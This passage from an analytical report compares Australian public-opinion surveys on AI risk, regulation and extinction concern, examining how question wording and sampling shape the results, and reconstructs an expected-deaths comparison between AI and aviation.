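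The question about likelihood probably follows Rethink Priorities' question, which used the same 50-year period and the same "moderately likely" threshold. In that American poll, 22% of people chose at least "moderately likely" for the next 50 years and 9% did for the next ten. The phrase has no agreed numerical meaning, so one person might use it for a 10% chance and another might require 40%. Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave each label a range, such as 60% to 80% for "somewhat likely". Other surveys offer no scale. The Australian pollster Roy Morgan asked a yes-or-no question about whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, and 25% said yes in 2025.

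SARA's respondents rated AI the third most likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid impact. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause, and AI came last of the five named threats. Only 4% chose it, while 42% chose nuclear war and 8% chose a pandemic. The difference in format alone could explain much of this contrast. If everyone thought nuclear war was the most likely cause and AI the second most likely, AI would rank second on ratings, but nobody would pick it as the most likely cause.

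Both formats prompted people to consider AI when they might not have thought of it themselves. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, let people name threats in their own words, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

### Prompted concern and missing costs

The forum reader suspected that SARA had drawn out more concern than people feel. Survey questions can do this by reminding people of dangers they rarely consider. Separately, they can encourage support for a policy by leaving out its drawbacks.

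Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people in their survey to one of three versions of a statement that a technology requires careful management. About 84% agreed when the statement was about AI and 82% when it was about robots. Almost nobody opposes careful management, so the result reveals little about what people would give up for it. SARA's questions on a regulator and the extinction statement were more specific, but people could still agree without accepting higher prices, slower progress or less money for other priorities.

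The team member who replied to the reader was unsure whether stating such downsides would have changed the answers, and asked for suggestions on how to state them better. One way would be to tell respondents what they might lose if the Government put risks first. SARA 2025 included some trade-offs of this kind.

The reader also thought the answers implied a chance of extinction above 5%, which was the public's figure in the forecasting tournament the team member had cited. SARA cannot confirm this, because "moderately likely" does not convert into a percentage.

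One American survey suggests that people may understate their fear of extinction from AI rather than exaggerate it. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people who are embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who expressed the belief themselves. The higher guesses may partly reflect respondents' own views, but respondents may also simply have been bad at guessing what other people think.

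## How SARA compares with other surveys of Australians

Several organisations have surveyed Australians about AI since 2023, using different samples and questions. None of the surveys below repeated SARA's questions word for word, so a difference between two results may come from the sample, the wording or a real change in opinion.

### Good or harm

SARA's respondents split evenly on whether AI would do more good or harm, with 4 in 10 on each side. The best check on this result is the Lowy Institute Poll, an annual survey by a foreign-policy think tank. Its respondents judged whether, on balance, the potential benefits of AI to society outweigh the risks or the risks outweigh the benefits.

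Between 4 and 17 March 2024, a month after SARA closed, the Lowy Institute (2024) asked 2,028 adults whether the risks of AI were greater than its benefits. Of these, 52% thought the risks were greater, 45% thought the benefits were, and 3% didn't know. When the Institute asked again between 2 and 15 March 2026, 64% of 2,013 adults thought the risks were greater and 34% thought the benefits were (Lyons-Jones, 2026, *Lowy Institute Poll 2026*). Both samples came from Life in Australia, a probability-based panel.

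Among people who took a side, the other survey's 2024 split was 54% to 46%, compared with about 50–50 in SARA. SARA's published figures are rounded to the nearest tenth, so the two results may not differ. On this question, an opt-in sample and a random sample produced similar results within weeks of each other.

The 12-point rise since then is too large to be chance, because random error in the difference between the two polls is about 3.3 points either way, allowing for the weighting. But the Institute changed its method between the polls. In 2025 it began selecting panel members partly by how they had voted, and it warned in *Methodology* (2025) that this might affect results closely tied to politics. Australians also became gloomier about other things. Between the same two polls, pessimism about the economy rose from 42% to 59%, and the share who see cultural diversity as positive fell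 from 90% to 73%. Some of the new worry about AI may reflect that general mood.

The pollster Roy Morgan found a similar trend with a different question. The share of Australians who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57% in August 2023 to 65% in October 2025. Half the respondents saw the statement reversed ("solves more problems than it creates"), which stops people who agree with everything from skewing the result. SARA's even split was probably right for early 2024 but is now out of date.

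### Extinction

Roy Morgan's polls also asked, by text message, whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and people could answer only yes or no. In the first poll, on 9–11 August 2023, 20% of 1,481 people aged 16 and over said yes, according to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023). In the second, on 2–4 October 2025, 25% of 3,543 people aged 18 and over said yes, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). The company weighted both sets of answers but doesn't explain in its releases how it chose the phone numbers. It ran the 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association that used the result to call for faster regulation.

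The five-point rise is about twice what chance would explain in simple random samples. Leaving out 16- and 17-year-olds can't account for it, because they make up only about 3% of the older group's population. The state results are much less reliable. Tasmania had the highest share of yes answers in 2023 (37%) and the lowest in 2025 (15%), a swing one would expect with a few dozen respondents.

In SARA, about one in three people thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least "moderately likely". The longer period should make SARA's figure higher than Roy Morgan's. The answer scale should make it lower, since someone who sees a 1% chance could honestly tell Roy Morgan that there is a risk, but would hardly call it moderately likely. But people don't always read questions so literally, and some will say no to any risk they consider remote. There is no sound way to convert one figure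 into the other. Both surveys found that a sizeable minority, but not a majority, take the possibility seriously.

In August 2025, 59% of 2,004 adults in a third survey agreed that AI is an existential threat to humankind, according to *AI* (2025) by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. The statement had no deadline, and "existential threat" can suggest the loss of a way of life as well as the death of everyone. This 59% and Roy Morgan's 25% were measured only two months apart, and Roy Morgan's own figure moved five points in two years, so most of the 34-point gap must come from differences in the questions and samples.

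The Minderoo survey also asked some open-ended questions. Only one of its 2,004 respondents mentioned AI when asked for the key issue facing Australia. When asked for the biggest risk of AI, 26% named job losses and 12% named a loss of control or something similar. These answers lend some support to the forum reader's suspicion that SARA led people to express more concern than they feel.

### Which harms worry people most

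Minderoo repeated most of its survey on 20–28 January 2026, with 2,010 adults. The polling company Talbot Mills Research ran both waves online. It set quotas for combinations of age, gender and region (interlocking quotas), then weighted the answers. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports the results, including how concerned people were about each of 17 possible harms.

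Some of the other surveys' results conflict with SARA's ranking. Surveillance and biased decisions came near the bottom of SARA's 14 outcomes, but 82% of Minderoo's respondents were very or moderately concerned about "data privacy breaches and surveillance" and 81% about "unreliable or biased outputs", the third and fourth highest figures. Each of these items combines two worries, so privacy breaches and unreliable outputs, rather than surveillance and bias, may account for most of the concern.

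Minderoo's item about AI becoming conscious and escaping human control came second to last, with 68%. SARA's top concern, unsafe or misaligned AI, was broad enough to include both this fear and everyday unreliability, and Minderoo's respondents were more worried about unreliability. The word "conscious" may have lowered the 68% figure, because people can fear losing control of AI without believing it will ever be conscious. Still, the result is a reason not to read SARA's top concern as fear of a takeover. The order of Minderoo's list is only weak evidence, since 18 percentage points separate the first item from the last.

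### How strict the rules should be

Minderoo's survey offered three approaches to regulation:

- "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation"
- "A balanced approach", with clear rules to protect people that still allow innovation
- "Minimal rules", which let the market decide unless problems arise

In January 2026, 53% chose the balanced approach, 36% strict rules and 5% minimal rules. The survey then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". With these leanings included, 69% favoured strict rules and 22% minimal rules.

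Of the 69 percentage points, 33 came from people whose first choice was a different option. The balanced option is attractive because it promises both protection and innovation, while the strict option is the only one with a stated downside. In Minderoo's earlier focus groups, most participants preferred balance but had little idea what it would mean in practice. The follow-up question showed which way these people lean, but the 69% figure alone doesn't show how weak some of those leanings may be.

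Minderoo can use the larger number in its SafeAI campaign. *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (Minderoo Foundation, 2026) describes a May 2026 meeting at Parliament House, where Minderoo brought AI experts together with the Deputy Prime Minister and other ministers. Its report on the focus groups noted "clear opportunities for Minderoo to articulate a role for the government". However, the campaign published both versions of the result and the wording, so readers can judge for themselves.

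The survey supports SARA's finding that 86% want a national body to regulate AI, since 89% of respondents favoured either strict or balanced rules. Support for strict rules also seems to be growing. The same pollster asked the same question in August 2025 and in January, and the share whose first choice was strict rules rose from 28% to 36%.

### SARA 2025 and the cost of caution

SARA 2025 had 933 respondents. Neither Noetel's article on the results nor the University of Queensland's notice explains how the team recruited them or whether it adjusted their answers to the census. Without the technical report, a reader can't tell whether the percentages are population estimates like those from 2024. The article also gives no new figures for any of the main 2024 questions, such as those on the regulator, the extinction statement or the balance of good and harm, so it can't show how opinion has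 changed. The team does not appear to have published a 2026 wave.

In the forum discussion, a team member had been unsure whether making the trade-offs more salient would have changed the 2024 answers. The article does report new questions that mention a cost:

| Question in SARA 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
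| Delay it by 50 years | A majority would support it |
| Accept a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and live 20 years longer | Half would not |
| Should government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% chose managing risks |
| Will government regulate too little or too much? | 74% fear too little, 26% too much |

These results partly address the doubt. Support for caution doesn't collapse when a question mentions a drawback, and most people accept even a very long delay. But the difference between the 80% and the two-thirds who backed a six-month pause in 2024 doesn't show that Australians have become more willing to wait, because the 2025 question promised a tenfold cut in risk.

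The main problem with the delay question is that respondents are told the danger is 5% and that waiting will remove nine-tenths of it. Suppose a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. Cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would then save 36 million lives on average, and few people would give that up to get better software sooner. A real government wouldn't know the size of the danger or how much a delay would reduce it, and would have to consider whether other countries would stop too. The downside of waiting is also vague, because the word "delay" doesn't bring to mind a particular job or a treatment for a sick relative.

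The benefit in the question about climate change and longer lives is more vivid, and respondents were much less cautious. If half wouldn't take the risk, up to half might. The risk is also smaller (1% instead of 5%), so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from naming the benefit. The researchers could find out by asking randomly chosen groups about different risks, delays and benefits.

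The last two questions in the table have a different weakness, the lack of a middle option. The 74% and 26% add up to 100%, so people who expected the Government to get regulation about right still had to pick a side. Minderoo's 69% to 22% is very similar once the undecided are left out (76% to 24%). Despite the different wording, about three-quarters of Australians in both surveys therefore leaned towards caution when there was no middle option. Answers to Minderoo's first question suggest that many of them would choose a middle option if they could.

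### The "4,000 times" comparison

SARA 2025 also found that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This result shows the standard people want when no trade-off is involved, and few people would ask for AI to be less safe than flying.

The claim that AI is "4,000 times riskier" than flying comes from a separate calculation based on expert forecasts. Noetel gives some of the inputs: a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, about 150 aviation deaths a year, and forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. He doesn't show how he combined them. He can't have compared the 2% directly with the risk per flight, because that would make AI 600,000 times riskier (0.02 × 30 million). His image of five Dreamliners crashing every day suggests that he compared deaths per year instead, because 4,000 × 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a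 day.

The forecasting tournament that came up in the forum discussion gives almost exactly this number. Its "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 0.38%. Counting 8 billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for a lesser catastrophe gives

(0.0038 × 8 billion) + (0.0175 × 800 million) ≈ 44 million expected deaths.

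Spread over 75 years, that is about 590,000 a year, or 3,900 times the toll from aviation. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, which works out to about 28,000 times the aviation toll and would explain the article's other figure, 30,000. These calculations are a reconstruction, and Noetel may have used slightly different inputs.

If the calculation is right, about two-thirds of the expected deaths come from a 0.38% chance of extinction, which can't be checked against accident records. Aviation's 150 deaths a year are actual deaths, while the 590,000 are an average across possible futures, in nearly all of which AI causes no such catastrophe. It is reasonable to compare a rare disaster with a frequent one by their expected deaths, but the article goes further when it describes daily plane crashes as the risk Australians "currently face". The survey's respondents gave no opinion on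 these calculations.

### Agreements and conflicts

| SARA 2024 | Other surveys | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 86% want a national regulator | 89% want strict or balanced rules (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) | Agree |
| Even split on good or harm | 52% put risks first in 2024, 64% in 2026 (Lowy Institute; Lyons-Jones) | Agree for 2024; opinion has since turned more negative |
| Two-thirds back a six-month pause | 80% back a ten-year delay that cuts risk (Noetel) | Agree that most would slow AI; the sizes aren't comparable |
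| 1 in 3 think extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 25% see a risk within 20 years (Roy Morgan); 59% see an existential threat (Minderoo Foundation) | The figure depends heavily on the question |
| Unsafe or misaligned AI is the top concern | Conscious, uncontrollable AI is 16th of 17 (Safe AI Campaign) | Conflict, partly from wording |
| Surveillance and bias rank lowest | Privacy and surveillance 3rd, unreliability and bias 4th (Safe AI Campaign) | Conflict, partly from wording |
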